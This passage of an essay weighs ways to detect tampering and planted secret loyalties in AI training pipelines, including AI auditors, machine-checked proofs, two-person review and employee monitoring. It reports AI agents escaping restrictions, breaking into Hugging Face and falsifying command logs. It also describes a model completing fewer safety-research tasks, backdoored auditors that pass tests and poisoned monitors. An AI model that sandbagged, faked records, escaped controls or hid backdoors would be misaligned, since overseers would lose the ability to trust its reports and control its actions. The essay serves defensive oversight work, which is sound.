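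Human labor would be the larger cost. If Luna wrongly flagged 6.3% of the changes and a person spent half an hour on each false alarm, reviewing them would take about 1,700 hours, or 0.93 person-years. Reading every change without AI help would take 16 to 29 person-years. But Luna would miss a quarter of the tampering, or more if a human attacker is subtler than Sol, the AI that planted these edits. Using Sol may also have made the planted edits easier for OpenAI's own models to recognize, although pairing them with honest edits should limit this.

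Wang and colleagues then used Luna to audit the published records of five AI systems that edit their own code or workspace. Luna flagged tampering in 18% to 85% of the steps, depending on the system. The researchers checked only a sample of its judgments by hand, so the true rates are uncertain. In the two systems with the longest runs, some edits from the first ten steps were still present in the final agent 80 to 100 steps later. If early tampering lasts that long, auditing every change as it happens is safer than auditing the finished system.

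### When the auditor may have the same fault

These tests assume the auditor is honest and measure whether it is skilled enough. A company that audits a model with another of its own models also has to check that assumption. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that developers often build monitors from their own internal models and now use them as the main check on agents inside the company. Such a monitor may have learned from the same poisoned data as the agents it watches. Attackers can also poison the smaller classifiers that serve as safeguards.

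An AI auditor's clean report is only as reliable as the auditor, unlike a proof, which a proof checker can verify even if nobody trusts its source. In Anthropic's exercise, one of the two models with no sabotage training wrote a clearly false report when tested as a monitor. Human auditors who work from an AI's summary, as they did in both sabotage tests, also depend on that AI's reliability.

Outside investigators can also have trouble trusting an AI auditor. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests escaped their restrictions and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), the evaluation organisation METR examined about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments. The team spent about $400,000 on AI to read them and had to ask OpenAI for more capacity, so the company under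 investigation apparently supplied at least part of the auditor. Hall and Thompson report that the investigators remained unsure whether the AI was telling the truth.

Current evidence suggests that disloyal auditors are rare. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested four Claude models and found no case in which they began to sabotage safety research unprompted. When the test started them partway through a sabotaged task, they continued the sabotage in 0% to 7% of cases. More worryingly, Shenoy and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra, one of the best auditors in the November test, completed fewer coding tasks when the tasks were presented as safety research. If an auditor reported no tampering, it would be hard to tell whether it had quietly tried less hard or had searched properly and found nothing.

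Even a model with no planted fault should not be the only check on its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that, across ten leading models, AI monitors judged an action more favourably when they had just produced it. The effect was much weaker or absent for actions by people or other models.

### Auditors from several developers

One remedy is to use AI auditors from different companies. Banerjee, who wrote *AI Integrity* with Aarne, argues that secret loyalties should be uncorrelated across companies, because a loyalty exists only where somebody has planted it. One attacker is unlikely to compromise every leading developer. If Claude, Gemini and GPT all examine the same work and one of them is disloyal, the other two should notice.

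This argument is strong when the threat is an insider at a single company. Banerjee says it fails if an attacker compromises every company, or if one company gets so far ahead that no other model can check its work. He thinks the second is more likely than not. An outsider might also tamper with several companies' models without breaking into any of the companies, since the models learn from much of the same web text.

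A second auditor must also notice what the first one overlooks, but honest models tend to overlook the same things. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

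Suppose two auditors each miss a quarter of all tampered changes, about the same as Luna. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers make the same error. If they miss tampering with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their misses have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two auditors' misses are independent, the chance that both miss a tampered change is 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.36, it rises to 0.0625 + 0.36 × 0.1875, or 13%. The table applies the formula to 1,000 tampered changes, of which one auditor alone would miss 250.

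| Relation between the two auditors' misses | Both miss | Extra changes the second auditor catches |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63 | 187 |
| Correlation of 0.26 | 111 | 139 |
| Correlation of 0.36 | 130 | 120 |
| Same misses every time | 250 | 0 |

Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers that read models' internal activity to judge whether statements were true. They measured a correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Switching to a different family barely reduced the share of false statements that both checkers accepted, from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share varied much more from one pair to another, between 0.5% and 29%, so a developer should test particular pairs instead of choosing them by company. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation for tampering.

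A large panel has the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges were worth only about two independent ones, and that all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items.

The second auditor also adds false alarms. If a person examines everything that either auditor flags, the flagged share of honest changes could rise from 6.3% to about 12%. For the team of 100 developers, judging these would take up to 1.8 person-years instead of 0.93. The extra work seems worthwhile, mainly as protection against a fault planted by one company. The last row of the table still applies to an attack that neither model can recognize.

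### An older or smaller auditor

A developer could also use as the auditor a model that existed before the suspected attack, or a small one whose training data people have examined. This resembles diverse double-compiling, and it depends on knowing where the model came from. A hash published years ago can rule out later changes to the weights, but not a fault that was already there.

The usual drawback is lack of skill. Qwen 3.5 9B, the small model in the harness study, located fewer than half of the tampered edits and wrongly flagged 35% of the honest ones. After extra training on examples of tampering, it located 83% of the tampered edits but wrongly flagged 81% of the honest ones, so people would still have to read most of the code.

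Better training can make a small auditor more useful. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 until it matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6 on their auditing tests. In early attempts, the auditor learned to invent alarming findings, and Rosu and Wang had to include models without hidden flaws to keep false alarms low. But whoever runs this extra training could plant a fault in the auditor, so it needs checking too.

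An older model may be good enough to judge a specific accusation. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) splits the checking of mathematical proofs between an AI that proposes errors and another that judges each proposal. An older open model, gpt-oss-120b, had an AUROC of 0.68 when judging whole proofs and 0.90 when judging specific proposed errors. With the split method, people had to review 46% fewer invalid proofs than when the AI voted on whole proofs, or 57% fewer with extra training, and no more valid proofs were rejected.

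In a search for tampering, a powerful but untrusted model could flag suspicious lines, and an older model could dismiss the weak flags before a person sees them. This would save human time, but a disloyal auditor could leave out lines planted by the attacker it serves. The older model would not catch the omission because it reviews only the flagged lines.

### Planted test cases

Developers can test an auditor by giving it work they have altered. If it catches all 60 altered cases, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of similar cases. Writing and checking those 60 cases would take 240 hours, assuming four hours each. The test also needs to include unaltered work, because otherwise an auditor that flags everything would pass.

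The result holds only for attacks like the test cases. AI can write test cases faster than people can, but its cases may be too easy. On ASMR-Bench, the best auditor's first repair was right for 68% of the alterations made by Claude Opus 4.6 and 42% of those made by people. The auditor must also be unable to tell a test from real work, or it could behave well only when tested.

Even realistic tests may not reveal that an AI auditor has a backdoor. If the auditor ignores tampering only when a certain phrase appears, and the testers don't know the phrase, it can pass every test. Catching planted tampering is therefore good evidence that an auditor can detect tampering, but much weaker evidence that it has no backdoor.

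### Keeping records for a later auditor

If no auditor today is both skilled and trusted, a developer can keep complete records for a future one that is. The text of a 15-trillion-token corpus takes up about 70 terabytes, which would cost about $1,400 a month to store at a monthly rate of $20 per terabyte. Code and logs would add to this, but the cost of storage is unlikely to stop a developer from keeping the records.

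AI auditors are improving quickly, which is a reason to wait. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott report that the lowest price of finding half of their planted errors with an AI fell about 90-fold in a year. If the price of reading a corpus fell as much, an AI pass that costs $600 million today would cost less than $7 million. Later auditors would probably recognize more kinds of tampering too.

The prospect of a later audit could also discourage attacks. Gans and Holden (2026) conclude in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that even rare random audits can deter AI agents from misconduct if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agents can't learn in advance what will be audited. They note that in the Hugging Face incident, some agents found ways to make a record of their commands show actions they had not taken. A log for later auditors therefore has to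 come from a system that neither the agent nor the insider directing it can change.

The later model also needs a separate origin, because a successor that today's compromised model helped build could be better at auditing without being more trustworthy. A model from another developer would be safer.

Delay is the most serious weakness. An audit 18 months later can identify the attacker and keep the fault out of future models, but it can't undo what the compromised model has already done. Keeping records makes sense in any case, but relying on them alone makes sense only for models that could do little harm before the audit.

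### What people still have to do

People first have to decide what the auditor should flag. Wang and colleagues define harness tampering without reference to intent, so their auditor reports careless shortcuts as well as deliberate attacks. In contrast, the AI agent that searched Slovak web text had instructions to ignore isolated oddities. A search for tampering needs its own rule, written by someone other than the auditor.

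They also have to choose how suspicious something must be before a person looks at it. Suppose ten of 1,000 research projects are sabotaged, and auditors perform as the people in Shenoy and colleagues' study did. If they flag every project with an estimated sabotage probability of at least 54%, they will flag about five sabotaged projects and 307 honest ones. Auditing each flagged project again for 90 minutes would take about 470 hours. Lowering the threshold to 30% would flag three more sabotaged projects, but the second audits would take about 1,100 hours.

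Judging the flags takes the most skill. Auditors in that study often listed the right diagnosis among several wrong ones and gave it a low probability, so somebody has to work out which diagnosis is correct. That person must then decide whether a real flaw is sabotage or an honest mistake, which may mean questioning the staff who made the change.

Finally, people have to test the auditor and retest it whenever it changes. Writing 60 fresh cases for each of four new versions a year would take 960 hours, or 0.53 person-years. Together with the work from Luna's false alarms, this comes to about 1.5 person-years of human work annually for the team of 100 developers. An insider who sees the test cases could prepare the auditor for them, so the testers should be independent of the team that builds it. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that outside evaluators work inside the developer and test its claims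 about its monitors.

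## Machine-checked proofs for 123 software libraries

An AI can write mathematical proofs of some properties of software, instead of giving judgments that people must take on trust. A proof checker, which is a much simpler program than the AI, then accepts or rejects each proof.

The checker goes through the proof one step at a time and checks that each step follows from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of logical rules. A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement, even from a dishonest author. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models. If the model produces nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

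### What Claude proved

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a company that specializes in machine-checked proofs. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of them are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software for crashes by running it on huge numbers of random inputs.

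Random tests cover only some possible inputs. Anthropic and Theorem converted 239 of the test programs into formal statements about every input under 64 megabytes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs address whether each program exits normally, without a crash, a failed assertion (a check built into the code) or a memory-safety error, such as writing outside the memory set aside for the data.

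Nobody can prove this about a program that does crash, so Claude had to deal with the bugs first. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed. One was a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Bugs like this matter because programs in a training pipeline open files that strangers have published, and an attacker might use a malicious file to exploit such a bug and take over the machine.

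Humans need to review the fixes, because an untrusted author wrote them and a no-crash proof doesn't show that a fix only prevents crashes. If there were 300 fixes and each took an hour, review would take 0.17 person-years.

The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). According to OpenNET, the proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions is about 600,000 lines long. People don't have to read the proofs, because the proof checker Rocq verifies them.

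These proofs would cover only part of what a training pipeline does. They leave out multithreaded programs, libraries loaded at startup, and faulty hardware. Large data jobs usually depend on the first two. At the average document length in the Olmo 3 mix, 64 megabytes holds about 9,000 documents, while Olmo 3's deduplication step started with 38.8 billion.

The proofs also apply only to programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few training clusters use. The same library compiled for another processor is a different binary and needs its own proof. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, a much more common design that is harder to describe formally. Neither project covers graphics processors, which do most of the arithmetic in training.

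### The comparison with seL4

Anthropic compares its project with seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose verification took about 20 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, verified 7,500 lines of C code with 200,000 lines of handwritten proof. It estimates that the whole project, including design and programming, took about 25 person-years. Lin (2026), in *Paper Notes*, attributes about 11 person-years of the proof effort to seL4 itself, which suggests that much of the rest went into tools that later projects could reuse.

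At that pace, verifying a training stack of 6.5 million lines would take 9,500 to 17,000 person-years, whereas one person could read it in 32 to 58 years. *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) attributes the high cost mainly to labour, because people wrote almost all of the seL4 proof by hand. AI removes most of the labour of writing proofs.

However, the proofs for the 123 libraries guarantee less than the seL4 proof, because they only rule out crashes. Trustworthy Systems proved that seL4 implements a mathematical specification of what the kernel is supposed to do, which also rules out wrong results. A program that deletes every third document and then exits normally would satisfy the no-crash property. So would a more carefully written version of the xz backdoor, because it could run an attacker's commands without crashing.

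The newer proofs are stronger in one respect, because they apply to the compiled program, whereas the original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler was correct and left out 1,200 lines of assembly and start-up code. Claude also produced at least one proof more like seL4's. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its compression format.

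The time needed to prove a single property is easier to compare. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that every transaction a blockchain accepts can pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks, or about 160 hours, in July 2025, when AI agents were much less useful for this work. It was about a model of the system, so someone still had to connect it to the running code.

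### What remains in the trusted base

A developer who relies on a proof has to trust the checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean, another widely used proof checker, display a bogus proof of the theorem as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and a later version fixes it. A dishonest author who knew about it might have passed off a false proof as valid. Running a second checker, written by other people, would make this much harder because the same trick would have to work on both. Checkers are compiled programs too, so they need protection against Thompson's backdoor.

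If the proof is about the binary, the compiler that built it does not have to be trusted. If Thompson's compiler had added its secret password to a login program, nobody could prove that the binary accepts only approved passwords. If the proof is about source code, a developer can use a compiler that has its own proof, such as CompCert. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* quotes a study that spent about six years of processor time testing compilers and found that CompCert was the only one its tests could not cause to produce wrong code.

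A proof about a binary also needs a formal description of what each processor instruction does, and the real chip has to match it. In a note on another Lean project, the Ethereum Foundation lists this description among the things a reader has to trust, along with conversion tools, the theorem statements and any axioms. An axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof, so a dishonest author could add one that assumes the conclusion. Software can list every axiom a proof uses, but a person has to decide whether each one is reasonable.

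The specification, which defines the property to prove, needs the most careful reading, because the checker can confirm that a program meets the specification but not that the specification is the right one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions.

### How long the specification takes to read

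Google's work on the messaging app Signal provides the clearest figures. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the app's encryption code. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, or one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications. Lean then checked the other agents' proofs against the approved specifications, so those agents couldn't make their task easier by changing the specifications.

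Reviewers could probably read at most 500 lines of specifications a day, the rate assumed for code audits, and dense mathematics could well slow them to 100.

| Text | Lines | Person-years at 500 lines a day | Person-years at 100 lines a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal specifications and processor description | 26,000 | 0.23 | 1.2 |
| Signal proofs | 6.5 million | 58 | 290 |
| Claude's proofs for 123 libraries | 180 million | 1,600 | 8,000 |

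Only the first row needs human readers. Developers could share part of that work, because everyone who uses the same type of processor can use the same description of it. The specifications for the 123 libraries should take less time to read, since they all state nearly the same property. If a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each of the 239 test programs, the work would take about 60 hours, plus the time to read the RISC-V description once.

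The Signal project took four weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). If all nine authors had worked on it full time, it would have taken 0.8 person-years, not counting any earlier work on the agents. The proofs covered only the part of Signal's library that handles one-to-one conversations, and left out the generation of encryption keys. The agents flagged about 1% of the code for people to examine more closely.

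People can test a specification as well as read it. The Google team put two old bugs back into test versions of the program and confirmed that each violated a theorem, which showed that the specification was strong enough to rule out those bugs. In the Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and a proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python. To check whether it also behaved like real Python, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter and real Python. The results matched 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known edge cases.

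### Proving that deduplication only removes documents

Suppose a developer wants to be sure that the program that removes duplicate documents never adds or edits one. Call the input documents x(1), …, x(n) and the output documents y(1), …, y(m). In plain words, every output document must be an exact copy of an input document, the program must not use any input document twice, and the documents must stay in their original order. In symbols, there must be positions

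1 ≤ s(1) < s(2) < … < s(m) ≤ n

such that y(j) = x(s(j)) for every j from 1 to m.

If the input is A, B, A, C, an untampered program outputs A, B, C, which are at positions 1, 2 and 4 in the input. If an insider changes the program so that it also outputs a poisoned document P, the property fails because P isn't in the input.

The proof works by induction, which means showing that the property holds at the start and that each step preserves it:

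1. Before the program reads anything, the output is empty, so the property holds.
2. Assume that it holds after k documents. The program then reads document k + 1. If it has seen the document before, it skips it and the output doesn't change.
3. Otherwise, the program adds an exact copy to the output. The new position, k + 1, is larger than all the earlier ones, so the property still holds.

This argument works for any number of documents, so it doesn't need a limit like Anthropic's 64 megabytes. The proof for the real code, which an AI would have to write, would take far more lines. If an insider had added an instruction to insert P after the millionth document, the argument would fail at that step, and no author could write a proof that a sound checker would accept.

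Small changes in wording can make a specification much weaker. "Every output document appears in the input" sounds almost the same as the full property, but it would allow the program to copy one poisoned document ten thousand times. Even the full property would allow the program to delete everything. To prevent that, the developer needs a second property, that every input document x(i) equals some output document y(j). If the program compares hashes instead of documents, the proof of this second property must assume that no two different documents share a hash.

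Near-duplicates are harder to specify, because the second property would have to define "nearly identical". An attacker's altered copy of a well-known page could still replace the original without violating either property, because the altered copy was in the input.

A reviewer might need a day to read such a specification and try cases like the empty output. At that rate, 100 steps would take 100 person-days, or 0.44 person-years. Somebody also has to confirm that the cluster runs the verified binary, by comparing its hash or using attestation.

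### What nobody knows how to specify

Much of the software around the training data has properties as definite as this one.

| Part of the pipeline | Property a proof could establish | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Data loader | Delivers exactly the documents on the signed list, in the order the random seed determines | Whether the documents on the list are safe |
| Quality filter | Keeps a document only if its score reaches the approved threshold | Whether the scoring model and threshold are sound |
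| Log | Never changes or deletes an earlier entry | Whether every event reached the log |
| Reward code | Returns the reward that the approved test specifies | Whether the test rewards the right behaviour |

A developer that calls its pipeline "formally verified" should therefore publish the properties it has proved. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about such proofs but notes that people use the phrase to mean many different things and that verified systems can still have bugs.

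Some statements about content are also precise enough to prove. Once investigators know the web address that an attacker's poisoned documents contain, they can use a program to remove every document with that address and prove that it missed none. But nobody knows how to state formally that a text will not teach a model a secret loyalty. A loyalty shows up in a model's answers to questions in ordinary language, and nobody has a mathematical definition that separates unfairly favouring someone from giving honest advice.

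Even with such a definition, whether a document does harm can depend on how many others accompany it and, in subliminal learning, on which base model is trained on it. A proof would therefore have to cover the whole training run and every question that users might later ask the model. For now, proofs could save people much of the work of reading a pipeline's code, but not the work of reading its documents.

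## Finding reviewers who are both skilled and trusted

Proofs, replays and AI auditors all leave some work for people who can recognize tampering and would report it. Nobody seems to have counted such people. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, Irwin (2026) reports that too few people have the skills to staff the independent auditors that many lawmakers now want, and that training more may take longer than many realize.

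Demand for reviewers is about to rise. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The deadline is part of a nonbinding accord with the Trump administration's AI task force (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

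### A rough count

Most people who know these pipelines well already work at the companies. Banerjee, who wrote *AI Integrity* with Aarne, guesses that a full list of people a secretly loyal model might serve would have 500 to 2,000 names. Most would be technical staff at leading developers with access to training infrastructure, so his list is also a rough count of the people with inside knowledge. If the companies could spare one in ten of them, they would have 50 to 200 reviewers, all checking their colleagues' work.

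Outside the companies, the UK AI Security Institute said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff, but much of its published work is about testing what models can do. Security firms employ many people who can audit code, but probably far fewer of them would recognize a poisoned training example.

Six companies, each with one team of 100 developers, would need about 190 to 350 full-time reviewers in total to have two people read every code change. That is probably more than the companies could spare. If an AI auditor read the changes first, and two people judged each flag and wrote the auditor's test cases, the six companies would need only about 18 reviewers. So there may be enough trusted people for this task, but only if the AI auditor is sound.

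### What vetting can and can't establish

In 2024 and 2025, a US top-secret clearance took about eight months, and the background investigation cost the government between $5,000 and $6,000. At the higher price, vetting 200 reviewers would cost $1.2 million, which is very little for companies of this size.

The delay is a bigger problem. The companies agreed to their deadline on 3 December, so anyone who applies for a clearance now will get it long after the auditors are due to start. In eight months, a developer could repeat Olmo 3's pretraining and the next two stages five times. US clearances also normally require citizenship, which rules out many of the foreign researchers at American AI companies.

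Investigators look for things like debts, crimes and undisclosed foreign contacts. That is a reasonable way to look for spies, but an engineer who would do anything for his own chief executive could easily pass, and so could a patient attacker with a clean record. Jia Tan spent three years earning the trust of xz's maintainer.

People also disagree about whom to trust. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some outside evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that funds a lot of AI safety research. No background check can settle that dispute, but it might help to let two parties that distrust each other choose one reviewer each.

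### Two people for every change

The best-known version of this safeguard is the two-person rule in US nuclear weapons work. At least two authorized people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or certain critical components, and each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

Separation of duties, a related safeguard, divides a job so that no single person controls all of it. For the contractor's 1,000 question-and-answer pairs, one employee could buy the data, another could review it and a third could start the training run. An insider in any of these positions would have to recruit the others or get past them.

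If both people have to read everything, the hours double.

| Work | Person-years, one reader | Person-years, two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Both Olmo 3 fine-tuning sets | 57 | 114 |
| First reading of 6.5 million lines of code | 32–58 | 64–116 |
| One year's changes by 100 developers | 16–29 | 32–58 |
| Judging an AI auditor's flags on those changes and testing the auditor | 1.5 | 3 |

AI makes code faster to produce but increases the human work needed to check each change. When a person writes a change, one reviewer is enough to satisfy the rule, because the author already understands the change. When an AI writes it, two people have to read it. If AI writes three-quarters of the changes, each one needs 1.75 readings on average, so the team of 100 developers would need 28 to 51 person-years of reading each year.

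A two-reviewer rule works better if authors can't choose their reviewers. Suppose a company has 20 reviewers and an attacker controls two of them. If the attacker can choose those two, the change passes every time. If software picks two at random, the chance of getting both is one in 190, and in every other case at least one honest person sees the change.

Honest people can also rely too much on each other. In August 2007, US Air Force crews mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber in North Dakota and flew them to Louisiana. Several people had skipped checks that would have revealed the warheads, and about a day and a half passed before anyone noticed. Similarly, a code change can get two approvals without being read if each reviewer assumes that the other has read it.

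Requiring two reviewers protects least when both have the same boss. Suppose each reviewer has a one-in-100 chance of being dishonest. If the two are independent, the chance that both are dishonest is one in 10,000. Now add a one-in-100 chance that the executive above them wants a backdoor and can make them approve it. A single reviewer would then fail about one time in 50, and two reviewers would both fail about one time in 100, so the second reviewer only halves the risk instead of reducing it a hundredfold.

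Nuclear forces have the same weakness. It takes two officers to launch a land-based missile, which stops a rogue officer, but both must obey a valid order from the president. At an AI company, the second reviewer should report to someone the executive can't dismiss, such as an outside auditor.

### What AI companies disclose

No leading developer seems to publish how many people must approve a change to its training data, or how much of that data anyone reads. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said access to model weights required authorization from two people. That protects the weights against theft, but an employee could poison the data without having access to the weights. Anthropic also said these protections were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders.

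Other disclosures contain little about approval. Anthropic and Microsoft AI describe reviewing the content of training data, not who could change it. It is also unclear whether AI developers have people review more of their code than the business-software company that He and colleagues studied did.

Outside assessments haven't filled the gap. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed these assessments as of December 2025 and found that they focused on models and comparatively little on how companies manage risk. System cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models, sometimes mentioned outside evaluators without naming them.

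Without revealing much to an attacker, a developer could publish the number of approvals it requires and the share of changes that people read in full. Customers could then at least tell whether its two-person rule involves real review or only a second signature.

### Watching people instead of data

Banerjee suggests that a company could avoid most of the reading by monitoring what its employees write to AI agents. He expects an attacker to use an AI research agent to plant a secret loyalty, because the work will probably be too difficult for one person. The attacker must then give the agent specific enough instructions to act on, in words or something close to them. Banerjee considers monitoring what employees write much easier than monitoring the agents themselves, whose work may become too advanced for people to follow.

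Reviewing employees' messages would take a modest amount of labour. If 2,000 employees each sent 100 messages of 50 words every working day, reading them all would take about 88 person-years a year. If an AI monitor flagged one message in a thousand and a person spent five minutes on each flagged message, the review would take 2.1 person-years a year.

Banerjee also argues that an attacker would plant a loyalty to only a few people. He puts about 25 in the high-priority group, mainly heads of AI companies and senior officials in the United States, its allies and adversary states. Including all the technical insiders produces the longer list of 500 to 2,000, whom he considers lower priority. Testers could check whether a model secretly favours each of them. Spending 16 hours on each of the 25 and two hours on each of 2,000 others would take 2.4 person-years per model.

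Catching an attacker once can also prevent later attempts, because the company can fire them and prosecutors can charge them. Banerjee concedes that this works less well against governments, which are hard to prosecute or expel from a network.

These totals are tiny compared with the 173,000 person-years needed to read Olmo 3's pretraining mix, but monitoring employees covers only some attacks. Outsiders can poison public web pages without ever writing to the company's agents. An insider could prepare poisoned examples at home with an open model and bring in only the finished file. Testing for loyalty to particular people would also miss a backdoor that switches off a model's safeguards for anyone who knows the password.

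Researchers also give AI agents such instructions for good reasons. To test auditing methods, Sheshadri and colleagues built models with secret geopolitical loyalties. A monitor would flag similar requests from a company's own safety team, and an attacker who joined that team could claim that their requests were safety research.

Senior insiders are the most serious problem for the proposal. Banerjee worries most about company leaders and states. Executives can bypass monitoring, and he expects them to be among the last employees AI replaces. To cover executives, someone outside their control would have to hold the logs and decide which messages to investigate.

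Privacy is another reason to have independent reviewers hold the logs. Employees may ask an AI agent about their health or how to report misconduct. If executives can read those messages, monitoring could expose people who might report tampering. The company could limit monitoring to agents that can change training data, code or weights, and require two outside reviewers to agree before anyone opens a flagged conversation. Some attacks would go undetected under these limits, but employees would have more reason to accept the monitoring.

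### How far outside auditors can see

Brundage of AVERI and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading developers. They recommend Level 1, the best of current practice, as a minimum. They consider METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report one of the first audits at this level. At Level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them and examine the organisation as a whole.

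Only at the highest level can auditors rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say that Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. For now, outside auditors can probably make tampering by a lone employee harder to hide, but they can't rule out tampering that the company's leaders conceal.

The companies also pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and that people wait before moving between the industry and auditing. Those safeguards are sensible, but a waiting period would keep some of the most skilled people out of a field already short of them.

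An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

One response is to place evaluators inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier. A misaligned model that only employees are using could also try to poison its successor. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its argument is strong in the case of tampering because the relevant evidence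 is in data and logs that outsiders rarely see.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including Apollo, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. An executive could still hide a small project from evaluators with that access, because they would see only what an ordinary employee sees.

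### Government evaluators and the draft SAFE AI Act

Government evaluators would not depend on the companies for their pay. Brundage and colleagues still favour mostly private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to recruit and keep enough experts. They also argue that leaving all the auditing to governments would concentrate too much power over AI in one place. That concern is reasonable, since Banerjee lists senior officials among the people who might misuse a loyal model.

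The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a case for government assessments. With only about five leading developers, it suggests, these could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. It also examines a proposed framework under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate models before release. Developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed a deadline, so the requirement would depend on the agency having enough staff to finish on time.

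The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone inside or outside the company used them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Two rival proposals, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, rely on independent organisations for testing.

Testing a model before its first internal use could catch an obvious fault before the model helps to train its successor. Testing alone would resemble Forethought's Plan C, in which auditors examine only the finished model. Evaluators would also need the training records to trace a fault to its source. The draft would let CAISI require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Regulators might use this power to set a minimum number of approvals for changes to training data and code.

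The proposal is still at an early stage. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November. Beyer said then that they were still seeking advice on the text, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). They released a discussion draft on 2 December, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service.

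Most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until mid-2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. The government could use the time to recruit evaluators and complete eight-month clearances, but it would compete with the six companies hiring auditors this month for the same few people.
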